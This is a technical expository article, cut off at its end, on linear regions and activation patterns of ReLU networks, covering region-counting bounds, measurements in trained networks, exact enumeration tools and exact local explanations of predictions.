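# What linear regions and activation patterns reveal about how neural networks generalise

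## What are linear regions and activation patterns?

A linear region of a neural network is a part of its input space on which the network computes a single linear function. If a network is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of unit, its whole input space divides into such regions. The network's function may look smooth and complicated overall, but it is made of flat pieces that meet at their edges. An activation pattern labels a region by listing which units are on and which are off there. Researchers have counted regions to measure how complicated a network is, and have used activation patterns to analyse individual predictions. The larger hope is that the regions explain why a trained network works on inputs that were not in its training data.

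A ReLU unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias to get a total z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise, so it outputs z when on and zero when off. A network stacks these units in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The number of layers is the network's depth. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit the training data, a collection of examples with known answers.

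A network can usually fit those examples easily, but its usefulness depends on its accuracy on test data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy. Even a network with high test accuracy and a small gap can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them.

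### Three units in the plane

A network with two inputs and three units is enough to show the whole construction:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

The first layer holds h1 and h2, the second layer holds g alone, and the value of g is the output.

A boundary is the set of inputs at which a unit switches between off and on. The boundary for h1 is the line x1 + x2 = 1, and for h2 it is the line x1 = x2. These lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four quarters: top, right, bottom and left.

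The boundary of g is less simple because h1 and h2 follow different formulas in different quarters. In the top quarter, h1 is on and h2 is off, so the sum inside g is x1 + x2 − 2, and g switches along the line x1 + x2 = 2. This line runs down to the right until it meets the boundary of h2 at (1, 1). Beyond that point, both first-layer units are on, so the sum becomes (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) − 1 = 2·x1 − 2, and the boundary of g runs straight down along x1 = 1 until it meets the boundary of h1 at (1, 0). Below that point, h1 is off, and the boundary of g runs down to the left along x1 − x2 = 1. In the left quarter, both first-layer units are off, so the sum is −1 everywhere and g has no boundary.

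Boundaries in deep ReLU networks generally bend this way. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for all but exceptional settings of the weights, a unit's boundary is flat inside each region that the earlier layers cut, so it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. They call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. A hyperplane is the equivalent of a line in the plane when there are more than two inputs.

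The activation pattern of an input is the list of on/off states of all the units, with 1 for on and 0 for off. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one pattern. (Some papers say "spline code" or "neural code" for the pattern and "polytope" for the region.) Three units allow 2³ = 8 patterns, and seven of them occur:

| h1 h2 g | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2, x1 > 1 | 2·x1 − 2 |
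| 1 1 0 | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2, x1 ≤ 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 2 | x1 + x2 − 2 |
| 1 0 0 | x1 ≤ x2, 1 < x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 − x2 > 1 | x1 − x2 − 1 |
| 0 1 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, 0 < x1 − x2 ≤ 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 0 |

The pattern 0 0 1 is missing because g cannot be on when both of its inputs are zero. It is normal for some patterns to be missing, and the number missing grows quickly as units are added. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly larger example, with two units in the first layer and four in the second. Six units allow 64 patterns, but only 22 occur in this network.

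A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function (strictly an affine one, since it may include a constant offset). The three-unit network has seven activation regions but only four linear regions. Its output is zero on four of the activation regions, and because those four touch one another, they form a single linear region.

The regions merge because g is the only unit in its layer. When g is off, the whole layer outputs zero, so the states of h1 and h2 no longer affect the network's output. Hanin and Rolnick identify this as one of two ways regions can merge; the other is a coincidence between the weights. They also prove that, for almost all weight settings, the network's gradient differs between any two activation regions that each have at least one unit on in every layer. The two counts should therefore be close in a network with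 wide layers, and the 7-to-4 ratio here is largely due to the example's small size.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, no two of them equivalent, and traced small mistakes in earlier papers to mixing them up. Some definitions depend on the states of the units, and others only on the function. Some require the pieces to be connected or convex, and some count pieces with no area. The paper's example, a network with six units, has between three and seven regions depending on the definition. The three-unit network above has either seven or four.

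### Convex pieces, one switch apart

Activation regions are always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in a region stays inside it. In the first layer, each unit's state imposes one linear inequality on the input. Once those states are fixed, the first layer's outputs are linear functions of the input, so each second-layer unit also imposes one linear inequality on the input, and the same holds for every later layer. An activation region is therefore the intersection of one half-space per unit, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex. For example, the region with pattern 1 1 0 is the triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (1, 0).

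Linear regions need not be convex. Reversing the signs inside g, so that g = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), leaves every boundary where it was but makes the output zero to the right of the bent boundary. That zero region is not convex, because it contains the points (1, 2) and (0, −2) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0).

Two activation regions that share a stretch of boundary generically differ in the state of exactly one unit. "Generically" excludes special cases such as two identical units, which always switch together. Hanin and Rolnick show that, with probability one over the weights and biases, the inputs at which exactly k units sit at their thresholds form a flat set with k fewer dimensions than the input space. A boundary between regions has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it comes from a single unit at its threshold. In the plane, two units reach their thresholds together only at a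 point, which is too small to separate regions. A switch in an early layer doesn't make later units switch at the same moment, because every unit's total varies continuously with the input. In the three-unit network, for example, going from (2, 1.9) to (2, 2.1) crosses the line x1 = x2 and changes the pattern from 1 1 1 to 1 0 1.

### The linear function of one region

Inside an activation region, each ReLU either passes its total on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Both operations are linear, and Sudjianto and colleagues write the result in closed form. Let W1, W2 and so on be the weight matrices of the layers, with one row per unit. For each hidden layer, let D be a diagonal matrix with that layer's part of the activation pattern on its diagonal. Multiplying a weight matrix by D sets the rows of the off units to zero and leaves the others alone. For two hidden layers and an output layer,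 the function's matrix is then

W3 · D2 · W2 · D1 · W1

and the biases, multiplied through the same way, add up to a constant offset. This matrix and its offset are the local linear map of the region: they give the network's output for every input in it.

In the three-unit network, W1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) with biases −1 and 0, W2 is the single row (1, 1) with bias −1, and W3 is 1. At the input (2, 0.5) all three units are on, so every row stays in the product. Multiplying W2 by W1 gives (2, 0), and the offset is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, so the output is 2·x1 − 2 = 2·2 − 2 = 2. Running the network directly gives h1 = 1.5, h2 = 1.5 and g = 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2, which is the same output.

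At (1, 2), the weights are the same but the activation pattern changes because h2 is off. Its row becomes (0, 0), the product becomes (1, 1), and the map becomes x1 + x2 − 2, which gives an output of 1.

Hanin and Rolnick write the gradient as a sum over paths, which gives the same numbers. Each path from an input to the output contributes the product of its weights, provided every unit on it is active. At (2, 0.5), the paths from x1 through h1 and h2 each contribute 1, for a total of 2. The two paths from x2 contribute 1 and −1, which cancel, so a small change in x2 doesn't affect the output there, even though x2 feeds two active units.

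### How many regions a network can have

In a network with one layer and two inputs, each unit's boundary is a straight line. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k-th line is cut into at most k stretches. Each stretch splits one existing region in two, so the line adds at most k regions. With 100 units, this gives at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions. There are 2^100 conceivable activation patterns, about 10^30, so nearly all of them are impossible.

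For m units and n inputs, the maximum number of regions is C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n), where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 theorem of Zaslavsky on hyperplane arrangements. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, point out that randomly placed hyperplanes reach this maximum almost surely. The maximum is below 2^m when there are fewer inputs than units, and equals 2^m otherwise.

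Interest in how depth affects the number of linear regions dates from *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), which found that, asymptotically, deep networks can have many more regions than shallow networks with the same number of hidden units. A year later Montúfar and colleagues improved the bound with a construction they describe as folding. For example, if two units receive the same input x, subtracting the second unit's output from the first's can give ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2). This rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. It folds the interval from 0 to 2 onto the interval from 0 to 1, so every later layer receives the same value for x = 0.3 and x = 1.7. A boundary that a later layer places at 0.3 therefore appears at both points in the original input. After a second fold in the next layer, a boundary appears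 at four points.

With n inputs and L layers of width w (at least n), repeated folding guarantees that some setting of the weights has at least

⌊w/n⌋^(n(L−1)) · [C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n)]

linear regions, where ⌊w/n⌋ is w/n rounded down. Arrange the 100 units from before as ten layers of ten, still with two inputs. Each of the first nine layers multiplies the count by 5² = 25, the last contributes 56, and the total is about 2 × 10^14, against 5,051 for the single layer. The absolute ceiling for N units is 2^N, the number of patterns.

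This exponential growth is for the weights that produce the most regions, which training may not find. For a few years, researchers used it to explain why deep networks outperform shallow ones.

### How many regions a trained network has

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied the average network instead of the one with the most regions. They count the regions that a straight line through input space crosses. For a network at initialisation, with its weights and biases still random, they prove that the expected count along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of units and to the segment's length. This is because a unit adds a new region each time its total crosses zero along the line. If the total changes at a moderate rate, it crosses zero only a few times, whichever layer the unit is in. Random weights don't produce the many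 repeated crossings that folding requires.

Networks can be built to have exponentially many linear regions, but adding noise to their weights can remove most of them. A known construction produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 units. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth vanished. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that large counts survive small perturbations, since every region has some volume. Both claims are true, because regions produced by many folds may survive only very small perturbations.

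Training could in principle steer networks towards such settings, so Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The networks reached test accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent. In each of six runs, they counted the exact number of regions along 100 lines. The count was very close to the number of units at initialisation. It dipped early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value through 20 passes over the data.

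They also measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. They divided the size of each unit's total by the length of that total's gradient and took the smallest result. At (2, 0.5) in the three-unit network, the division gives 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06 for h1 and h2, and 2/2 = 1 for g, so the nearest boundary is the vertical stretch at x1 = 1. In the MNIST networks, the average distance over 10,000 random points stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, where n is the number of units.

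*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, by Hanin and Rolnick, extends the analysis from lines to whole regions. For a network with N units and n inputs, where N is at least n, the average number of activation regions per unit volume is at most (T·N)^n / n!. The constant T depends on how steeply the units' totals change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. Over the whole plane, their heuristic gives an average of about N²/2 regions. For 100 units that is 5,000, almost the same as for a single layer.

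The same paper includes a harder test, on tasks that should reward having many regions. The network had two inputs and three layers of 32 units, and it had to memorise random points with random binary labels. Because such labels have no pattern, fitting them requires a function that rises and falls many times. The N²/2 estimate for this network is 4,608 regions, while the folding formula gives more than 34 million for some setting of its parameters. The number of regions rose during training, and rose further when there were more points to memorise, but it never exceeded a small multiple of 4,608. Changing the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights made little difference. Training failed on the largest set of points.

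These results have held up well in theory. Goujon and colleagues extended the bound along lines to a broad family of piecewise linear networks, again with no exponential effect of depth on average. However, the theorem assumes that steepness and bias clustering stay bounded. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees this during training, where the evidence comes from experiments with small fully connected networks. The bound also depends on the number of inputs. When a network has fewer units than inputs, as a 96-unit network on MNIST does, the bound per unit volume is 2^N, which does not restrict the number of regions at all. The MNIST experiments show that lines and planes through the input space meet few regions, but nobody counted the regions of the full 784-dimensional space. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is intractable, under standard assumptions, even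 with one hidden layer, so work on large networks has to rely on estimates.

### Why the partition might explain generalisation

If training barely changes the number of regions, the number alone seems unlikely to explain what training achieves, though whether it predicts test accuracy is a question for experiment. Where the regions lie, and how large they are near the data, may still matter. Hanin and Rolnick use the local density of regions as a proxy for the local complexity of the function, because fitting complicated data seems to require many small pieces. In their MNIST networks, regions first grew and then shrank as test accuracy rose. They speculate that this happened because the networks learned broad patterns early and individual examples later.

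They similarly suggest, about adversarial examples, that two inputs closer together than the typical distance to a boundary probably share a region, so the network is unlikely to classify them differently. This is only a rule of thumb, because a linear function can cross a decision threshold in the middle of its region. Suppose the three-unit network assigns an input to class A when its output exceeds 1. Around (2, 0.5) the output is 2·x1 − 2, so the class changes at x1 = 1.5, which is half a unit away. The nearest region boundary is a full unit away.

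People kept working on the partition despite such gaps because it is exact. Many methods for explaining a prediction fit a simple model that only approximates the network around that prediction. Within a linear region, the simple model matches the network with no error, and Sudjianto and colleagues relied on this when they proposed to "unwrap" a trained network into an equivalent set of linear models. The linear map for a given input is also easy to compute. Running the network once on the input, a forward pass, already computes every unit's total and so gives the activation pattern, and the map follows from the pattern and the weights. The partition and its maps together fully describe the function the network computes. If the difference between a network that generalises and one that has memorised its training data lies in that function, it must therefore be present in the partition or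 its maps.

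## How can regions be measured in a network too large to enumerate?

Looking for that difference requires measuring the partition, but most networks have too many regions to list. Stargalla and colleagues show that the problem quickly gets harder with depth. For a network with one hidden layer, an algorithm can efficiently decide whether there is more than one linear region. With two or more hidden layers, this question is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm answers it efficiently in every case. Under common assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor either. Researchers therefore measure the regions in a small part of the input space: a box with few dimensions, a plane, a line, or the surroundings of a single input.

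### Every region in a small box

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists all the regions inside a bounded box of any dimension, working through the network one layer at a time. For each first-layer unit, it checks whether the unit's total is positive in some parts of the box and negative in others. This check is a linear programme, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. A unit whose total keeps one sign throughout the box cannot split it, so the method ignores that unit. It then starts from one region, steps across each face into the neighbouring regions, and continues until it finds no new ones. This search cannot miss a region, because flat boundaries cut a convex box into pieces that all connect through shared faces. The method then repeats the search for the second layer inside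 each piece, and so on through the network.

The number of linear programmes needed to count every region can grow like L · w^(nL + 1) for a network with L layers of width w and n inputs, so the number of inputs is in the exponent. Wei and colleagues trained a single layer of 64 units and counted its regions in a box running from −1 to 1 along each input. They found 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five, the largest number of inputs for which they report a full count. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. For networks trained on those images, they picked two input dimensions at random and counted only the regions visible in that projection.

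Parallel computing somewhat increases the number of regions that can be enumerated. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) reports a full enumeration of more than a hundred million regions for networks trained on part of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. An ordinary image classifier could have far more regions than that.

### A plane through a large network

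*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes regions only on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, which lets it handle image classifiers with over a hundred million weights. The user chooses a flat polygon in the input space, for example one that passes through three training images. Within the polygon, the boundary of every first-layer unit is a straight line. SplineCam computes the points where these lines meet one another or the polygon's edge, sorts the points along each line, and traces out the pieces that the lines enclose. For each piece, it then computes the local linear map of the layers so far, which determines where the next layer's boundaries run within that piece. After the last layer, the pieces are exactly the parts of the activation regions that lie inside the polygon. Applying the same calculation to a classifier's output gives the decision boundary,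 the set of inputs where the network switches from one class to another.

In a plane, n lines cross at most about n²/2 times, so the work grows with the square of n rather than exponentially. For a random one-layer network with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions. In a convolutional network trained to distinguish two kinds of cat, three large slices through the input space contained between 60,455 and 119,895 regions each, and each slice took between 5 and 14 minutes.

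Humayun and colleagues' pictures of the VGG networks are exact for modified versions of them. VGG networks normally contain max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small patch of an image. Max-pooling is piecewise linear and fits the theory, but the researchers replaced it with averaging and with convolutions that skip positions because this was simpler.

### What the plane leaves out

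The plane shows only the regions it crosses, and it makes boundaries look further away than they are. Suppose the shortest path from an input to a flat boundary is one unit long. Projecting that path onto a random plane through the input typically shrinks it to about √(2/n) of its length, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, this fraction is 0.026, so the boundary appears about 39 units away in the plane. An input can therefore seem far from any boundary when one is very close. This matters for adversarial examples, because an attacker looks for the direction in which the output changes fastest instead of picking one at random.

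Consistent with this, Humayun and colleagues found in their timing tests that fewer boundaries crossed a slice of fixed size as they increased the number of inputs.

A plane chosen to pass through three training images, rather than at random, still gives a biased view of the network's regions. Every point on it is a weighted combination of those three images, so most of the plane consists of blends that don't resemble anything in the data.

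The same team tested how much the choice of plane matters by centring 20 randomly oriented slices on each of five training images, using VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. The average region size varied from slice to slice, but its spread was 13 to 30 times smaller than the largest spread of region sizes within a slice. They concluded that one slice might be enough. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an average over many regions nearly always varies less than the regions themselves, and none of the 20 random planes is likely to contain the direction to the nearest boundary. The test suggests that random slices resemble one another, but it does not show that they resemble the full-dimensional partition. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension of SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices as a task for future research.

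### Crossings along a line

Measuring regions along a line takes even less computation, and can also be done exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every point where the segment between two inputs crosses a boundary. Each first-layer unit's total changes at a constant rate along the segment, so its values at the two ends determine where it reaches zero. Between consecutive first-layer crossings, the same calculation works for the second layer, and so on. With l layers of d units, the number of pieces could in principle grow like d^l. In practice, most units keep the same state along the whole segment, and the calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

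Checking only a few hundred points along the line can give wrong results, as Sotoudeh and Thakur found in two cases. In a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid a collision, sampling missed a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a longer stretch of "weak left". Sampling also caused errors in integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by averaging the network's gradient along a line from a blank image to the input. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the usual sampled average was off by 25 to 45 per cent.

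The measure that needs the least computation compares the activation patterns at the two ends of a line and counts the units whose states differ, which is the Hamming distance between the patterns. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) divides this count by the straight-line distance between the two points to estimate how densely boundaries fill the space between them. In a one-layer network, the count is exactly the number of boundaries the line crosses, because each unit's total input changes at a constant rate along the line and can reach zero only once. In a deeper network, a unit can switch off and on again along the line, and the count misses both switches.

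The three-unit network is already deep enough for this to happen. Along the straight line from (0, −2) to (0, 3), x1 stays at zero and the patterns are as follows:

| x2 | h1 h2 g |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0 1 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 0 1 |

The line crosses four boundaries, but the patterns at its ends, 0 1 1 and 1 0 1, differ only in h1 and h2. The unit g switches off at x2 = −1 and on again at x2 = 2, so it is in the same state at both ends.

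*Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains that the Hamming distance between two regions is a lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed by any route between them, straight or not. Here a detour reaches that bound. Going from (0, −2) to (3, 0) crosses only the boundary of h1, and continuing to (0, 3) crosses only the boundary of h2, with g on all the way. The detour therefore crosses two boundaries, equal to the Hamming distance, while the straight line crosses more.

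The shortcut never overcounts crossings, and the ones it misses always come in pairs. Units have more chances to switch back along a longer segment, so even after dividing by distance, the shortcut tends to underestimate the density of boundaries between points that are far apart. Adding intermediate points can reduce this error. In the example, the pattern at the midpoint (0, 0.5) is 0 0 0, so each half of the line has a Hamming distance of 2, which gives the correct total of 4.

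### Boundaries around one input

Planes and lines run a long way from any particular input. To study what happens close to the data, and to repeat the measurement many times during training, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, introduced the local complexity count. (Other work uses "local complexity" for a density, the expected amount of boundary per unit volume.) The procedure is short:

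1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Along each direction, place one point at distance r on either side of the input. These 2P points are the corners of a small solid, which serves as the neighbourhood.
3. Pass all the corners through the first layer, and count the units whose totals are positive at some corners and negative at others.
4. Pass the layer's outputs on to the next layer, count again, and continue to the end of the network.

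The usual settings are P = 25, which gives 50 corners for each input, and r = 0.005, with the results averaged over roughly 1,000 inputs. Measuring 1,000 inputs took about 28 seconds on one graphics card for a ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier) trained on the full ImageNet collection of photographs.

With P = 1, the count is the Hamming distance between two points on either side of the input. The full procedure extends this endpoint shortcut to more directions, and its errors have the same cause. If a unit's total is positive at one corner and negative at another, it must pass through zero somewhere between them, so every counted unit has a boundary inside the neighbourhood. In the first layer, every unit with a boundary inside the neighbourhood is also counted, because a flat boundary cannot cut the neighbourhood without separating its corners. In later layers, a boundary can bend into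 the neighbourhood and out again between corners, and the count then misses it. For example, on the line from (0, −2) to (0, 3), where P = 1, r = 2.5 and the input is (0, 0.5), the count is 2 and omits g.

Humayun and colleagues call this weakness deformation. Each layer stretches and folds the neighbourhood, so the corners outline it less and less accurately. They measured the distortion around 1,000 training images in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It grew almost exponentially with depth when the radius r was large, but stayed small for r up to about 0.014. A ResNet18 trained on the same data gave a similar limit. The default radius is about a third of that limit. Because the limit comes from only two networks and one set of images, it would need to be checked again for differently scaled inputs or a much deeper network.

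Random directions cause the same problem here as they do for a plane. In 3,072 dimensions, even the best aligned of 25 random directions typically has only about 4 per cent of its length perpendicular to a given boundary. With r = 0.005, a flat boundary has to come within about 0.0002 of the input before it separates any corners. The best alignment improves very slowly as directions are added, so the count would level off even if it missed most of the boundaries within distance r. Humayun and colleagues found that the count levels off as P grows on a randomly initialised network, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that a low-dimensional neighbourhood is good enough.

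They also compared the local complexity count with SplineCam, computing both around 500 MNIST training images at 20 points during the training of a three-layer network. The two curves rose and fell together. They can agree only in shape, because SplineCam counted regions on a plane while the local complexity count covered units in 25 dimensions. The count is therefore most reliable for comparing one network at different points in training. Comparing two architectures is riskier, since a wider network has more units to count.

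### Smooth units and transformers

All the exact methods rely on the network being piecewise linear. This still allows some common components that look nonlinear, such as batch normalisation. It rescales each unit's total using averages over the data, but these averages are fixed once training ends, so Wei and colleagues can treat it as one more linear step.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not piecewise linear. Many use GELU units, which replace the sharp corner of the ReLU with a smooth curve: GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Softmax attention combines information from different positions in a text by taking a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. Layer normalisation divides a set of values by their standard deviation, which also changes with the input. Because of attention and layer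 normalisation, a transformer's output would curve within a region even if all its units were ReLUs.

Black and colleagues describe a partial fix for smooth units, taken from earlier work on splines. The activation pattern becomes a list of probabilities, and the local map becomes an average of all the regions' maps, weighted by those probabilities. In a single GELU unit, for example, the "on" map, which outputs z, gets weight Φ(z), and the "off" map, which outputs zero, gets the rest. At z = 3 the weight on the "on" map is 0.999, so the unit behaves almost like a ReLU there. The weight falls to 0.69 at z = 0.5 and passes smoothly through one half at z = 0.

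In experiments, researchers usually keep the binary pattern and call a unit on when its total is positive. Black and colleagues did this for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model. These layers contain the GELU units and process each position in the text separately. Humayun and colleagues ran the local complexity count on the feed-forward layers of a 12-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare. They placed their neighbourhoods in the embedding space, which represents each character as a list of numbers, because text itself can't be shifted by a small distance such as 0.005. The attention layers influence these units' totals but add no states of their own. A "region" of a transformer is then the set of inputs for which the totals of a chosen group of units have the same signs.

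Under this definition, every input still has a pattern, and Hamming distances still make sense. The totals still vary continuously, so if a unit's total has different signs at two points, the unit must have switched somewhere between them. The local complexity count therefore works unchanged. However, each region no longer has a single linear map, and regions are no longer guaranteed to be convex with flat sides. SplineCam and the exact line method have no linear equations to solve, except inside a single feed-forward block with ReLU units, which is still piecewise linear in its own inputs.

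A high count also means something different in a GELU network. In a ReLU network, many boundaries near an input mean that the network has many different linear functions there. A GELU network has no distinct pieces, so a high count means that many units have totals near zero, where the GELU curve bends most, and the function may be strongly curved around that input.

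## What does the linear map of one region explain about a prediction?

Inside one region a network is a linear model, so each coefficient gives the change in the output when one input feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. At (2, 0.5) in the three-unit network, for example, the coefficients are exactly 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which rewrites a network as a tree that branches on the states of the network's units, even calls explanations of this kind "ground truth".

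LIME, a widely used tool for explaining single predictions, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on them and fits a simple model to the results. If the copies fall on both sides of a boundary, the fit blends two maps. Around (2, 1.9), the network computes 2·x1 − 2 for copies with x2 below x1 and x1 + x2 − 2 for copies with x2 above x1. The fitted coefficients fall between (2, 0) and (1, 1), and no region of the network has such coefficients.

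### Exact explanations of very small networks

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) require an explanation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Their method, OpenBox, explains a class's score by that class's row of the local linear map. It also explains why the input falls in its region, using the linear inequalities that define the region and leaving out those whose boundaries never touch it.

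Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on images of clothing, training one network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers. Each network had 784 inputs, ten hidden units and 8,000 training images. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as its method guarantees. The predictions of LIME's fitted models differed slightly from the network's for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. To measure consistency, the researchers compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. For about half the images, OpenBox's two sets of coefficients pointed in exactly the same direction because both images lay in the same region. LIME's explanations were much less consistent.

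The consistency result depends heavily on the networks being small. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns, but the training images produced only 78 in one network and 23 in the other, so neighbours often share a region. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) trained larger networks on MNIST, the smallest with 128 hidden units, and found that even in simple networks fewer than 1 per cent of inputs shared a map with another input. OpenBox would still be exact for these networks, but its guarantee of consistency would apply to very few inputs.

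Chu and colleagues also ran a test that an exact explanation could have failed. They set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed more when OpenBox chose the pixels than when LIME did. However, they used networks with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero, and in each network a single region, and therefore a single linear map, covered over 98 per cent of the training images. This is about the most favourable setting the method could have.

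### From single predictions to a whole network

Sudjianto and colleagues use the same maps to review an entire network. They work mostly with tables of data, such as loans, where a specialist can check whether a coefficient makes sense. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run every training example through the network and group the examples by activation pattern. Regions without training examples drop out here.
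2. Compute the local linear map of each remaining region.
3. Rank the regions by the number of training examples they hold.
4. Inspect them. Plots show whether a feature's coefficient keeps its sign from region to region, and a table compares each map's accuracy inside its own region with its accuracy on the whole training set.
5. Merge regions that lie close together and have similar coefficients, absorb small clusters (under 30 examples, say) into large ones, and fit a new linear model to each cluster.
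6. If a smaller network is wanted, flatten the result into one hidden layer with one unit per cluster, and train it a little further.

They tried this on a one-dimensional wave, two noisy concentric circles, 506 Boston house prices with 13 features, and 9,871 credit records with 35 features. The table gives the number of regions in one trained network and the test results averaged over 100 repetitions. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

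| Data | Regions | Clusters after merging | Original | Merged | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave (squared error) | 64 | 10.3 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 |
| Circles (AUC) | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 |
| Houses (squared error) | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 |
| Credit (AUC) | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 |

Many of these regions are nearly empty. In the house-price network, 82 regions (52.9 per cent) held a single house. For the classification tasks, Sudjianto and colleagues counted regions whose examples all belonged to one class, which includes every region with a single example. These made up 84.9 per cent of regions for the circles and 98.2 per cent for the credit records. The credit network had about 7,900 training examples for its 7,423 regions, so at least 6,900 regions must have held just one. One example is not enough to check a map with 35 coefficients,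 and Sudjianto and colleagues interpret only regions with enough data, which excludes nearly all of the credit network's regions.

We may learn little about the rest of the network from one region's linear map, even if the region contains many examples. In the circles network, the map of the second-largest region, with 60 examples, had an AUC of 0.916 inside the region but 0.496 over the whole training set, which is no better than guessing. In the credit network, by contrast, several maps did better on the full training set than in their own regions, and their coefficients were much alike. Merging confirmed that these maps were redundant. In the worked example it left a single cluster, so one ordinary logistic regression could replace thousands of exact maps.

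The most detailed case is a network with two layers of five units that predicts mortgage defaults from 55 features. It had 62 regions. The largest held 2,303 loans, and 14 had only one loan or only one outcome. Higher credit scores lowered the predicted risk and larger loans relative to the house's value raised it, as a banker would expect. Merging regions left three clusters and raised the test AUC from 0.8316 to 0.8388. In a cluster of 747 loans, 90 per cent of which defaulted, the most important feature was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In a safer cluster of 219 loans, it was whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. The model for this safer cluster reached an AUC of 0.987 on its training loans, which looks like overfitting because it had 55 features and so few loans.

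Merged models, however, no longer match the original network exactly. They are fitted afresh to the data, and the original network only determines which model applies to which loan. This may suit a bank that wants an accurate and readable model, but anyone who wants to know what the original network computes gets a surrogate, much like the one LIME fits but with better-chosen neighbourhoods.

### How many different maps does a network need?

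Sattelberg and colleagues used clustering to measure how much the maps near a data set repeat one another. For each of the ten digits, they collected the coefficients that produced its score on every training image and sorted them into clusters. They then replaced each test image's own coefficients with the centre of the nearest cluster, and counted how often the highest score was still correct. Sattelberg and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

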